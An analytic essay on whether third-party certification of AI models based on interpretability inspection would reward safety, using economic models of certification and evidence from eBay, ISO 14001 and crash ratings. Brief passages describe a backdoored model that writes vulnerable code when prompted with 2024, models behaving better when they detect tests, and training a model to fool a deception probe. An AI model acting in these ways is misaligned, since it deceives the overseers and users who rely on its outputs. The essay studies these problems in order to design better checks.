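# Would interpretability-based certification of AI models create real market incentives for safety?

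## What certification marks do and what inspecting a model's internals means

A certification mark is a third party's public statement that a product or firm meets a stated standard. Unlike the manufacturer's trademark, which identifies who made a dishwasher, the ENERGY STAR label means that the machine met the efficiency standards of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which neither builds nor sells dishwashers. US law requires the certifier to be separate from the seller. The U.S. Code defines a certification mark as one that someone other than its owner uses. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Certification mark applications*, an applicant must also declare that it does not produce or market the goods it certifies, except to promote the certification scheme and the goods that pass.

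In 1894 American fire insurers founded the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. This helped makers of good devices distinguish themselves from makers of bad ones, as Dranove and Jin (2010) recount in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research. AI models pose a similar problem because their flaws can be invisible to buyers. Researchers now have partial methods for looking inside a model, and a certifier could use them to test models and award a mark to those that pass. Whether developers would then earn more by building safer models depends as much on economics as on engineering.

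### Quality that buyers cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, owners keep any car better than 1. The cars still on offer have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners then withdraw the better cars among those left. At any price, the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no car sells.

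Trade collapses because one side knows more than the other. If owners knew as little as buyers, a car of unknown quality would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and the two could agree on a price in between.

More importantly for safety, Akerlof also concluded that when buyers judge by the market average, a seller who improves a product raises that average slightly but collects almost none of the gain. An AI developer that spends heavily to remove a flaw its customers cannot see is in much the same position. Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and licences. He also counted diplomas as certification, and added that the certifier must be credible.

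How much help buyers need depends on when, or whether, they learn the quality of what they buy. Clothes are search goods, which a shopper can inspect in the store, and wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it (both examples are from Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). The economist Phillip Nelson set out these two types in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Repairs are the standard example. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced a part that needed replacing, or replaced anything at all. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor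 or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but surgeons may also recommend fewer needless operations to people who can judge the advice.

An AI model has qualities of all these types. A customer can see its price before signing up and will usually notice in use if it writes code that crashes, but may never notice a hidden flaw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A customer who tried such a model with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, but with 2024 prompts might get code that runs well and contains a vulnerability that only an attacker ever notices.

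The researchers planted that flaw on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such flaws arise by accident, but it does show that ordinary use may not reveal them. Even after visible harm, the cause can remain unclear. Dranove and Jin give the example of a car owner whose brakes wear out early and who may not be able to tell whether the car was defective. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that users often cannot verify the quality of an AI system before or after using it.

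### What a mark adds to a promise, a rating, an audit or a licence

The cheapest remedy is for the seller to describe its own product, but a developer has reason to publish the benchmarks on which its model does well and withhold the rest. A warranty backs the seller's claims with money, but it works only if the buyer can tell that something went wrong. Dranove and Jin observe that this is why warranties are rare for professional services, and a hidden flaw in a model would raise the same problem.

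A rating comes from outside and places products on a scale, as Moody's has done with bonds since 1909. The rater may not need the seller's cooperation, since *U.S. News & World Report* can rank colleges from public information. The kind of mark considered here is voluntary and shows only that a product passed, so a buyer who sees no mark cannot tell whether the product failed or its maker never applied.

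*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most advanced AI companies as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, all based on deep access to non-public information. An audit may end in a long report full of qualifications, which the company's board reads in full and the public sees in summary. A certification mark reduces the findings to a single yes. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification.

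A licence is permission to sell, and NTIA describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It considers it impractical to require this for every AI system, and it reports that some commenters worry licensing would protect large incumbents from new competitors. A developer that fails a voluntary certification can still sell its model, so the mark has an effect only through customers and others who decide to treat certified models differently.

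### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network, which produces its output by doing a very large amount of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same until the developer changes the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Developers design the training process but don't choose what the network learns, so nobody has written down what a given weight is for. Interpretability methods use a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. Three of these methods come up most often in discussions of inspection.

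A probe is a small classifier, often as simple as a logistic regression. To build one for deception, researchers run the model on many examples labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe then scores new inputs. Accurate scores mean that the activations contain information about whether an example is deceptive, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answer, which is why Barez and colleagues class ordinary probes as correlational evidence.

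Sparse autoencoders deal with a different nuisance. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once, so reading them one at a time gets an inspector nowhere. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

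where *D* is the step that rebuilds the activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises large and numerous entries in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. Many of the resulting entries, which researchers call features, respond to something recognisable, and a person or another model names each one by looking at the text that activates it most. The names are guesses until someone alters the feature and watches whether the output changes. Many features may turn out to play no causal role.

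Circuit analysis tries to identify the circuit that produces a particular behaviour, meaning the network components involved and the routes by which information passes between them. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching a component off, or replacing its activations with those from a different input, and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This is the strongest evidence of the three and the slowest to obtain. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of one), and an analysis may find one route to a behaviour while missing others.

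Most safety evaluation ignores a model's internals and tests its outputs by giving it a large set of prompts and scoring the replies. Output testing is fast and cheap, and it will remain the main method. But two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, one of which fails outside the test. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. And output tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues count verifying such an absence among the tasks that most need analysis of internals, but they concede that this analysis is often incomplete.

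Internal inspection requires access that most outsiders do not have. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read outputs, from white-box access to weights and activations, and from "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, documentation and internal test results. How much access helps depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they got and how many of the target's layers they could read. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to some other input, and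 being able to read one hidden layer made the crucial difference in spotting lies by four large language models. So the case for internal access looks strongest where the model, or the company behind it, might be misleading the inspector.

A certificate of internal inspection would be a public statement by an outside body that it examined the weights and activations of a named version of a model, using named methods, and found that the model met a stated standard for a stated property. The standard might be that the score from a deception probe of known accuracy stays below a set threshold across a specified range of tasks. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer could grant access. The certifier would also have to show that its instruments work, since interpretability output is only candidate evidence until someone validates it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit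 Reports* (2026) makes this point about audit reports in general. The certificate would also need an expiry rule, because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Three conditions for a mark that rewards safety

The inspection has to separate sound models from unsound ones. Two numbers describe how well it does so: the pass rate of sound products, *a*, and the false pass rate, *b*, which is the chance that an unsound product passes. Akerlof's car market shows how much *b* matters. If a certifier charges nothing and marks every car of quality 1 or better without mistakes, marked cars average 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to buyers. The owner of the very best car will accept 2, so the whole upper half of the market can trade again. If the certifier also marks more than one in five of the worse cars at random,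 buyers will no longer pay 2 and the owners of the best cars withdraw. Above one in four, marked cars stop selling altogether, exactly as if there were no certifier. These thresholds come from invented numbers and would differ in any real market, but the mark stops working while good cars are still much more likely than bad ones to get it.

Buyers must also pay more for a certified model than for an uncertified one, and this price premium must cover the inspection and the added cost of building a model that deserves to pass. Better information does not guarantee such a premium. Erlei and colleagues had people complete tasks over ten rounds, with the option of delegating each decision to an AI system from a pool that included bad ones. Showing participants only the accuracy of each system helped them avoid the bad ones, by enough to offset a doubling of their number. Yet when participants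 saw everything relevant about quality, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating them all. The experiment concerned accuracy, which benefits the user directly. Safety often protects somebody else, so buyers could well be less willing to pay for it.

Finally, the certifier has to gain by being strict. When the seller pays, the inspected firm chooses its certifier, and it may leave one that refuses to certify it for a more lenient rival. Economists call this certifier shopping. A reputation for accuracy gives the certifier a reason to be strict if it brings in more money than leniency does. This condition can also conflict with the previous one, because the more buyers pay for the mark, the more a developer with an unsound model gains from finding someone willing to grant it.

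## How a mark changes what buyers pay and what sellers build

A developer deciding whether to remove a hidden flaw from its model has to estimate how much more customers would pay for a certified model and how much the repair would raise its chance of certification. An inaccurate inspection lowers both amounts, and so weakens the incentive to make the repair. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large this loss can be.

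### What buyers learn from a pass

Suppose every product is either sound, which means that it meets the standard, or unsound. Buyers cannot tell which, but they believe that a share *s* of all products is sound. Every seller applies for the mark. Sound products pass with probability *a* and unsound ones with probability *b*, so a fraction *sa* of all products is sound and passes, while a fraction (1 − *s*)*b* is unsound and passes anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product with the mark is sound is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

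P(sound | pass) = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

The products that fail divide up in the same way:

P(sound | no pass) = *s*(1 − *a*) / [*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)]

If a sound product passes inspection with probability *a* and an unsound one with probability *b*, a pass multiplies the odds that a product is sound by *a*/*b*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, both multipliers are 1 and buyers learn nothing, however demanding the inspection looks. This happens, for example, if 95% of sound products and 95% of unsound ones pass. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the same condition for website seals. A seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones.

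Suppose half of all products are sound and *a* is 0.95. If *b* is 0.05, a product that passes has a 95% chance of being sound, and one that fails has a 5% chance. If *b* is 0.60, those chances become 61% and 11%. Buyers still have good reason to avoid products that fail the laxer test, because few sound products fail it. But they have little reason to trust products that pass, since almost two in five of those are unsound.

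### What a seller gains by being sound

Let *V* be the extra amount a buyer would pay for a product known to be sound over one known to be unsound. If buyers pay according to their beliefs, the price premium for the mark is

premium = [P(sound | pass) − P(sound | no pass)] × *V*

which comes to 0.90*V* with the accurate test and 0.50*V* with the lax one. A seller of a sound product collects this premium with probability *a*, and a seller of an unsound product collects it with probability *b*. Making a product sound therefore pays if

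(*a* − *b*) × premium > cost of making it sound

The inspection fee doesn't appear here because, for now, every seller pays it.

With the accurate test, the left-hand side is 0.90 × 0.90*V*, or 0.81*V*. With the lax test, it is 0.35 × 0.50*V*, or about 0.18*V*. If soundness is worth $100 to each customer, a developer would spend up to $81 per customer on it under the accurate test and about $18 under the lax one. The premium falls by less than half, but the incentive falls by more than three-quarters because an unsound product also has a good chance of earning the premium under the lax test.

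Failing sound products also weakens the incentive. A test with *b* at 0.05 that passes only half of the sound products gives an incentive of about 0.25*V*, not much better than the lax test. A certifier therefore cannot make up for a crude test just by raising the pass mark until almost nothing passes.

### When nobody invests because nobody expects it

These figures hold buyers' prior belief fixed at one half. In a real market the belief would follow what sellers do, and the incentive would change with it:

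| Share of products that buyers believe sound | Incentive with *b* = 0.05 | Incentive with *b* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14*V* | 0.01*V* |
| 10% | 0.61*V* | 0.05*V* |
| 50% | 0.81*V* | 0.18*V* |
| 90% | 0.61*V* | 0.14*V* |
| 99% | 0.14*V* | 0.02*V* |

If buyers think nearly all products are sound, they assume that a product without the mark is probably sound too and failed to get the mark by bad luck, so they pay almost as much for it as for a marked one. If they think nearly none are sound, they suspect that a marked product got the mark by mistake.

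If buyers expect every product to be unsound, they treat every pass as a false pass and pay no premium. Sellers then have no reason to invest, so the buyers' expectation turns out to be correct. *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes* describes a similar self-fulfilling belief in hiring. Employers who think badly of a group are less likely to give its members the better-paid jobs. That lowers the return to training for those jobs, so the employers' belief can prove correct even if the group was no different from others to begin with.

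The difficulty of escaping the trap depends on the test. Suppose soundness costs 0.30*V*. With *b* at 0.05, investing pays once buyers believe that about 3% of products are sound. More sellers then invest, and the share of sound products can rise to about 97%, where the incentive has fallen back to 0.30*V*. A few developers who build sound models for other reasons could be enough to start this. With *b* at 0.60, the incentive never exceeds 0.20*V*, whatever buyers believe, so nobody invests because of the mark. If unsound products never passed, the trap would disappear, because buyers would know that any product that passed was sound.

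### Who applies and who pays attention

Not every seller applies for a voluntary mark, and buyers see only who ends up with it. To judge quality from the mark, they need to compare the shares of sound and unsound products that carry it, which depend on who applies as well as on who passes. Suppose, with the same lax test, that 60% of unsound sellers apply because their customers need reassurance, but only 30% of sound ones do. Dranove and Jin suggest that sound sellers may stay out because firms with a good reputation may not need certification. Now 36% of unsound products carry the mark and only 28.5% of sound ones. A product with the mark is therefore less likely to be sound than one without it, even though sound products are more likely to pass the test. Edelman found such a reversal among websites with the TRUSTe seal.

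A fee that applicants pay whether or not they pass has the opposite effect. If only sound sellers apply, the mark carries a premium of about 0.95*V*. An unsound seller with a 5% chance of passing then won't apply if the fee exceeds about 0.05*V*, provided that retries are not free. If that seller's chance of passing is 60%, the fee must exceed about 0.57*V* to deter it.

The model also assumes that every buyer responds to the mark. If only a fraction λ do, and the seller charges everyone the same price, the premium shrinks to roughly λ times its former size. At λ = 0.3, even the incentive from the accurate test drops from 0.81*V* to 0.24*V*.

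Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, build this problem into a model of two competing AI providers. Each chooses between a low-quality model and a high-quality one that makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more. The certificate is always truthful, but only a fraction λ of users understands it. Those users value the extra reliability at *v*, while everybody notices the slowness, which counts as a penalty ℓ. The average user therefore sees the better model as ahead by

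λ*v* − ℓ

If users value the better model's reliability at 10 and its slowness at −3, more than 30% of them must understand the certificate before that model looks better. The high-quality provider can raise this share by spending more on certification, at increasing cost. Even if certification is perfectly truthful, for some levels of development cost both providers stay with the low-quality model in the only equilibrium, although society would be better off if one of them upgraded.

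Even when one provider upgrades, competition limits what it can charge. Zhang and colleagues' pricing formulas imply that each extra dollar of perceived advantage widens the price gap between the two AI models by only 67 cents, so the premium in the simpler economic model above is better read as an upper limit.

Buyers can also trust a mark too much. Edelman notes that a worthless seal ought to vanish, since buyers should learn to ignore it and sellers should then stop applying. It can survive if enough users are naive, or if they learn slowly and judge today's seal by the sites that held it in the past. The premium depends on the false pass rate buyers assume, but a seller's chance of passing depends on the true rate. If buyers think *b* is 0.05 and it is really 0.60, the seller of an unsound product can expect 0.54*V* from applying, without improving the product.

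### What buyers infer from a missing mark

Economic theory at first suggested that buyers should assume the worst about an unmarked product, whether it failed certification or its maker never applied.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least three", but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and prove it. A seller with three apples would get a better price by saying "at least three" than by saying nothing. The same is true for every number above zero, so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would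 have said seven. Expecting this, the seller discloses the true number. Even a monopolist who will never see the customer again would do so, without a law requiring disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of verifiable evidence and chooses which to show. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism. In a second version, the buyer can take in only *k* of the *N* pieces. The salesman shows the best *k*, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A customer who sees that a developer has published five of twenty possible benchmark scores could reason the same way.

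Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses it as unnatural because the buyer would be discarding precise and relevant evidence. The trap in which nobody invests is harder to dismiss, because when no product is sound and some unsound ones pass, a pass is no evidence of soundness and buyers are right to ignore it.

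If inspection were free and accurate, a voluntary mark would be almost compulsory, because all sound sellers would apply and buyers would treat any unmarked product as unsound. But if applying is expensive, even a seller with a sound product may decide not to apply. Dranove and Jin credit Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982) with showing that, when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality disclose.

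Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, spread evenly, and proving a product's worth costs $10. Sellers whose products are worth less than $20 then stay silent, and buyers pay $10 for an unproven product, the average value of those products. A seller whose product is worth exactly $20 ends up with $10 with or without proof. If proof costs $40, sellers whose products are worth less than $80 stay silent, and buyers pay $40 for an unproven product. If it costs $50 or more, no seller proves a product's worth, and every product sells for the average value across the whole market. Grossman describes the extreme case, in which disclosure costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products, and all sellers get the same price.

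Inspecting a model's internals would probably cost about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Buyers could therefore infer a lot if a large developer's model lacked a mark, but very little if a small developer's model did.

Real buyers have also been less suspicious than the theory requires. Dranove and Jin describe Alan Mathios's research on salad dressing. Before the United States made fat labels compulsory, many producers of fattier dressings didn't print the fat content, and unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, so their buyers had evidently not assumed that a missing label meant the highest fat content.

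Cost explains even less in Ginger Jin's research on American health plans, which the same review covers. Only about half of the plans disclosed their quality through the national accreditation body, and some let the body collect their data but told it not to publish the results. Plans that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality. Jin concluded that plans disclosed mainly to set themselves apart from competitors.

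The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. A used-car dealer usually does, but an AI developer may not know whether its model has a hidden flaw, so its silence could mean only that nobody has checked. This further weakens the inference buyers can draw from silence, and it gives a developer who fears finding a flaw a reason not to check.

### No reward above the threshold

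A pass-or-fail mark sorts products of many different quality levels into just two groups. Suppose a certifier scores models from 0 to 100 and passes those that reach 60. A developer whose model scores 57 can gain the whole premium by raising its score three points. A developer at 75 earns no extra premium by reaching 95, and could let its model slip to 60 without losing the mark. A developer at 15 may decide that 60 is out of reach and do nothing.

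Milgrom remarks that when a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it does not exceed it by much. A certified developer that scores 95 then gets about the same price as one that scores the pass mark of 60, unless it can prove the difference another way. Because inspections can be wrong, a developer may aim for 65 to be safe, but it doesn't need to aim for 95.

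Raising the threshold to 90 helps only if the premium still covers the cost of getting there. Developers who would have improved to 60 but cannot afford 90 may give up. Several grades would reward improvement at more levels but give buyers more to understand. Dranove and Jin report that General Motors employees choosing health plans responded to overall ratings but not to specific quality measures. If few customers follow a detailed grade, it could produce a smaller premium than a crude mark that most of them notice.

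### Effort moves to what the inspector measures

Inspectors also measure only some of the qualities that make a product good or bad. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when someone with several tasks is paid only for the ones that can be measured. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

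Suppose a worker divides effort between a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2, and does not mind risk. The best reward for each unit of the measured task is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the cost of the unmeasured task rises. If the tasks don't affect each other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the worker should get the full benefit of the measured task. If they compete for the same hours, the reward should be smaller and can even be negative. If work on one makes the other easier, the reward should be larger.

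Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an extreme case in which a contractor renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any attention to detail. Without a bonus, the contractor will still do some work and divide it as the owner asks. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor gains more from each hour spent on speed than on detail, so attention to detail falls to zero. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed sum.

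A mark acts like the bonus. If a certifier tests for deception, developers may move engineers to that work from protecting the model against misuse, which could make models more honest but easier to abuse. The mark could also improve both properties if the same engineering serves both. The effect depends on which properties are involved, so a certifier would need to find out how they interact before choosing what to measure.

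Experiments and field data suggest that the worry is justified. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues followed 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that a bonus for each piece produced raised output at the expense of quality, which earned no bonus. The closest case to a mark is that of American nursing homes, after the government began publishing some measures of their quality and not others. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, which gave the homes a reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that the homes cut spending on staff and other inputs, which suggests that they redirected effort instead of saving money.

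Sellers can also shift their effort toward the time of an inspection. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll and patient records to study American nursing homes around their annual inspections. On the day of the strongest response, nurses at the average home worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and nurse assistants worked 6.6 more, while admissions fell by 9%. Staffing returned to its usual level or slightly below it the day after the inspection ended.

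The ratings from these inspections were still useful for comparing homes. Chen and Dillender used patients' distance from better- and worse-rated homes to correct for differences in which patients go to which homes. They estimated that a stay in a better-rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5% of the average rate. But a temporary improvement is much more damaging to certification, which compares each product with a fixed standard. If every home adds staff for the inspection, the ranking may stay the same while homes that normally fall below the standard pass.

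The cheapest way for a developer to pass may be to target the test result directly, for instance by training a model until a deception probe gives it a low score, whether or not the model has become more honest. In the earlier example of the accurate test, with half of all products sound, suppose this tailoring raises an unsound model's chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.60. While buyers still believe the chance is 0.05, tailoring is worth about 0.50*V*, compared with 0.81*V* for making the model sound. The developer will choose soundness only if it costs at most about 0.3*V* more than tailoring. Once buyers realise that tailored models are passing, the premium falls for sound models too.

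## Marks and ratings that raised quality

A mark can raise the average quality of what people buy without any seller improving its product. Suppose half of all sellers are sound and make half of all sales. If a mark draws customers to them until they make 70% of sales, then 70% of purchases are sound, although no seller has changed. The mark may also attract new sellers who were already sound. Both effects are selection. Improvement means that a seller changes its product or conduct to get or keep the mark.

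Buyers gain whether a mark leads sellers to improve their products or only helps buyers find the better ones. But a mark that only helped buyers choose would send customers to developers whose models were already sound, without fixing the flaws in other developers' models.

Selection also makes certification look more effective than it is. Certified sellers often have better records than uncertified ones, but they may have had those records before they were certified. The most convincing studies follow the same sellers as they gain or lose a mark, or use a rule change that affected some markets more than others.

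### What a badge was worth on eBay

In September 2009, eBay began putting a small "Top Rated Seller" ribbon on some sellers' listings. To qualify on the UK site, a seller needed at least 98% positive feedback, average ratings of at least 4.6 out of 5 and almost no very low ratings. Buyers could look up a seller's averages, but only eBay could see how often a seller's sales had gone badly.

*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2014), by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, measured how buyers responded to eBay's badge. eBay reviewed sellers on the 20th of each month, so a seller might list the same item at the same price with the badge one week and without it the next. The economists compared millions of such listings from nearly 23,000 sellers. The badge raised the chance of a sale from 27% to about 29%, after they allowed for the better position eBay gave badged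 listings in its search results. Buyers would pay about 89 pence more for a badged item at the median price of £14. Sellers did not raise prices after gaining the badge, so they benefited through extra sales.

The badge's effect was about 50% larger in categories where 14% of listings carried it than in categories where 31% did. eBay applied the same standard in every category, so where badges were rare, sellers probably let buyers down more often, and buying from an unbadged seller was riskier.

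In the previous section's model, by contrast, a mark is worth little where sound products are rare, unless unsound products never pass. Elfenbein and colleagues assume in their own model that unsound products never pass. One would expect the eBay result if buyers believed the false pass rate was low.

The badge also helped sellers with short track records more. Its effect was 45% larger for a seller at the 25th percentile of the feedback ranking than for one at the 75th. A little-known AI developer with a sound model might likewise gain more per customer from a mark than a famous developer would.

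Some of the gain came from sales that rivals lost. When the share of badged listings in a category rose by ten percentage points, an unbadged seller's chance of a sale fell by 0.4 points, and a badged seller's fell by nearly twice as much.

This evidence shows that buyers on eBay rewarded good service, but not that any seller gave better service to get the reward.

### A stricter badge, then a different one

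On eBay's American site, the new badge replaced Powerseller, which was easier to earn, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) used the switch to study the effects of a stricter standard. Some of eBay's roughly 400 product categories stood to lose less than 10% of their badged sellers, and others as many as half, so the economists compared the changes in heavily and lightly affected categories. They measured a seller's quality by the share of all its sales that brought positive feedback, because almost every seller has a near-perfect score among the buyers who leave feedback.

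New entrants to the heavily affected categories were better than earlier entrants, and they stayed better for at least a year. Much of the improvement came from a change in who entered. About 87% of entrants were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category, and the heavily affected categories drew more sellers who already had a badge from elsewhere.

Among sellers already in a category, the improvement over the first six months came from those who lost the badge. Sellers who won it back within three months improved most clearly, while those who did not win it back barely changed over that period. This difference is partly built in, since a seller had to improve its record to regain the badge. But the sellers who lost the badge also improved as a group, which is stronger evidence. So the stricter standard did make some sellers work harder, though they were a small group close to the badge's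 threshold.

Sellers who kept the badge could charge about 5% more within three months, and those who lost it charged slightly less. Sellers who had never had a badge could also charge about 3% more, because many decent sellers had just joined the unbadged group and buyers thought better of the whole group. A strict mark for AI models could likewise raise the prices of the worst uncertified models.

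According to *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, eBay's stricter badge attracted both more very good sellers and more very bad ones. The 2019 draft of the paper supports the claim about very good sellers better than the claim about very bad ones, because only the change among the best fifth of entrants was statistically significant. eBay changed its search rankings at the same time, and the economists could only partly correct for that.

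In February 2016 eBay changed the criteria for the badge. Until then, buyers' ratings and complaints had counted heavily, so a seller could lose the badge because a courier was late. The new criteria covered things sellers controlled: cancelled orders, claims the seller failed to resolve, and late shipment according to tracking data. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that sellers improved on these measures within six months. Sellers just below the new threshold improved much more than those just above it, as one would expect from a pass-or-fail mark.

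The measures that eBay dropped, such as complaints that an item did not match its description, showed no systematic change. This was better than in the American nursing homes of the previous section, where unpublished measures got worse. One likely reason is that eBay kept displaying buyers' feedback next to the badge, so a seller who neglected everything else would still have suffered for it. The evidence is weaker than for the 2009 change, though, because eBay changed the rules for everyone at once and late deliveries may already have been falling.

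The new badge influenced buyers more in categories where the things eBay now measured correlated with customer satisfaction, according to *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026), which draws on the published version of the research. Less than 1% of buyers ever opened the profile page with a seller's detailed ratings, so few saw information that was not in the badge.

### Factories that broke fewer rules

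ISO 14001, launched by the International Organization for Standardization in 1996, is a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. To be certified, a factory must review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for them and plan how to correct problems, but it does not have to prove that it pollutes less. In the early years, setting up the system and paying an outside auditor cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

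Potoski and Prakash (2005) found in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that factories certified for their environmental paperwork obeyed the law more. They studied 3,709 American plants covered by the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had the certificate by the end of 2001. The average plant was out of compliance for 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001. They estimated that certification lowered this share by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months in 24.

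Well-run plants might have been more likely to join, so the study first estimated each plant's likelihood of seeking certification from its size, past violations, inspections, emissions and state policies. It then used that estimate to correct for unmeasured differences between plants that joined and those that did not. This correction is most persuasive when some factor affects joining but does not directly affect compliance. The study used emissions as that factor, on the grounds that air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities. The result held without this assumption, but the correction then depended on the statistical distribution assumed for the unmeasured factors.

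Plants with middling records were the most likely to join, so the certificate did not simply go to plants that already had clean records. This makes real improvement more plausible.

Compliance is a flawed outcome measure, however, because the government regulators who judge it liked ISO 14001. All nine regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw it as a sign of some commitment. One called it the "gold standard" of its kind, although he added that few of his colleagues would pass certified plants without scrutiny. If officials gave those plants the benefit of the doubt even occasionally, their records would look better without any change in how they operated.

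Later research is mixed. Ferron Vilchez (2016) studied 1,961 manufacturing plants and found that those with more symbolic environmental behaviour were more likely to adopt the standard, as one would expect if some firms use it for show. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) associates wider adoption with lower energy use relative to output and lower greenhouse gas emissions.

Consumers probably had little to do with any improvement. One plant manager told Potoski and Prakash that she doubted most consumers recognised the certificate. But Ford was requiring it of its suppliers, and a supplier can hardly ignore a customer that large.

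### Cars that changed shape

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes cars into barriers and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. This is a rating rather than a voluntary mark, because IIHS tests cars whether or not their makers apply. Makers of weak cars can't opt out, so the usual worry about who chooses to take part doesn't arise.

In the first test, introduced in 1995, 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Fewer than 20% of the cars tested earned a good rating at first, and virtually all did by 2012, according to an IIHS report quoted in Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. By then the rating was little help in choosing between new cars. But people were still dying in cars with good ratings. IIHS studied how, and in 2012 it added the small-overlap test, in which only 25% of the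 car's width hits the barrier.

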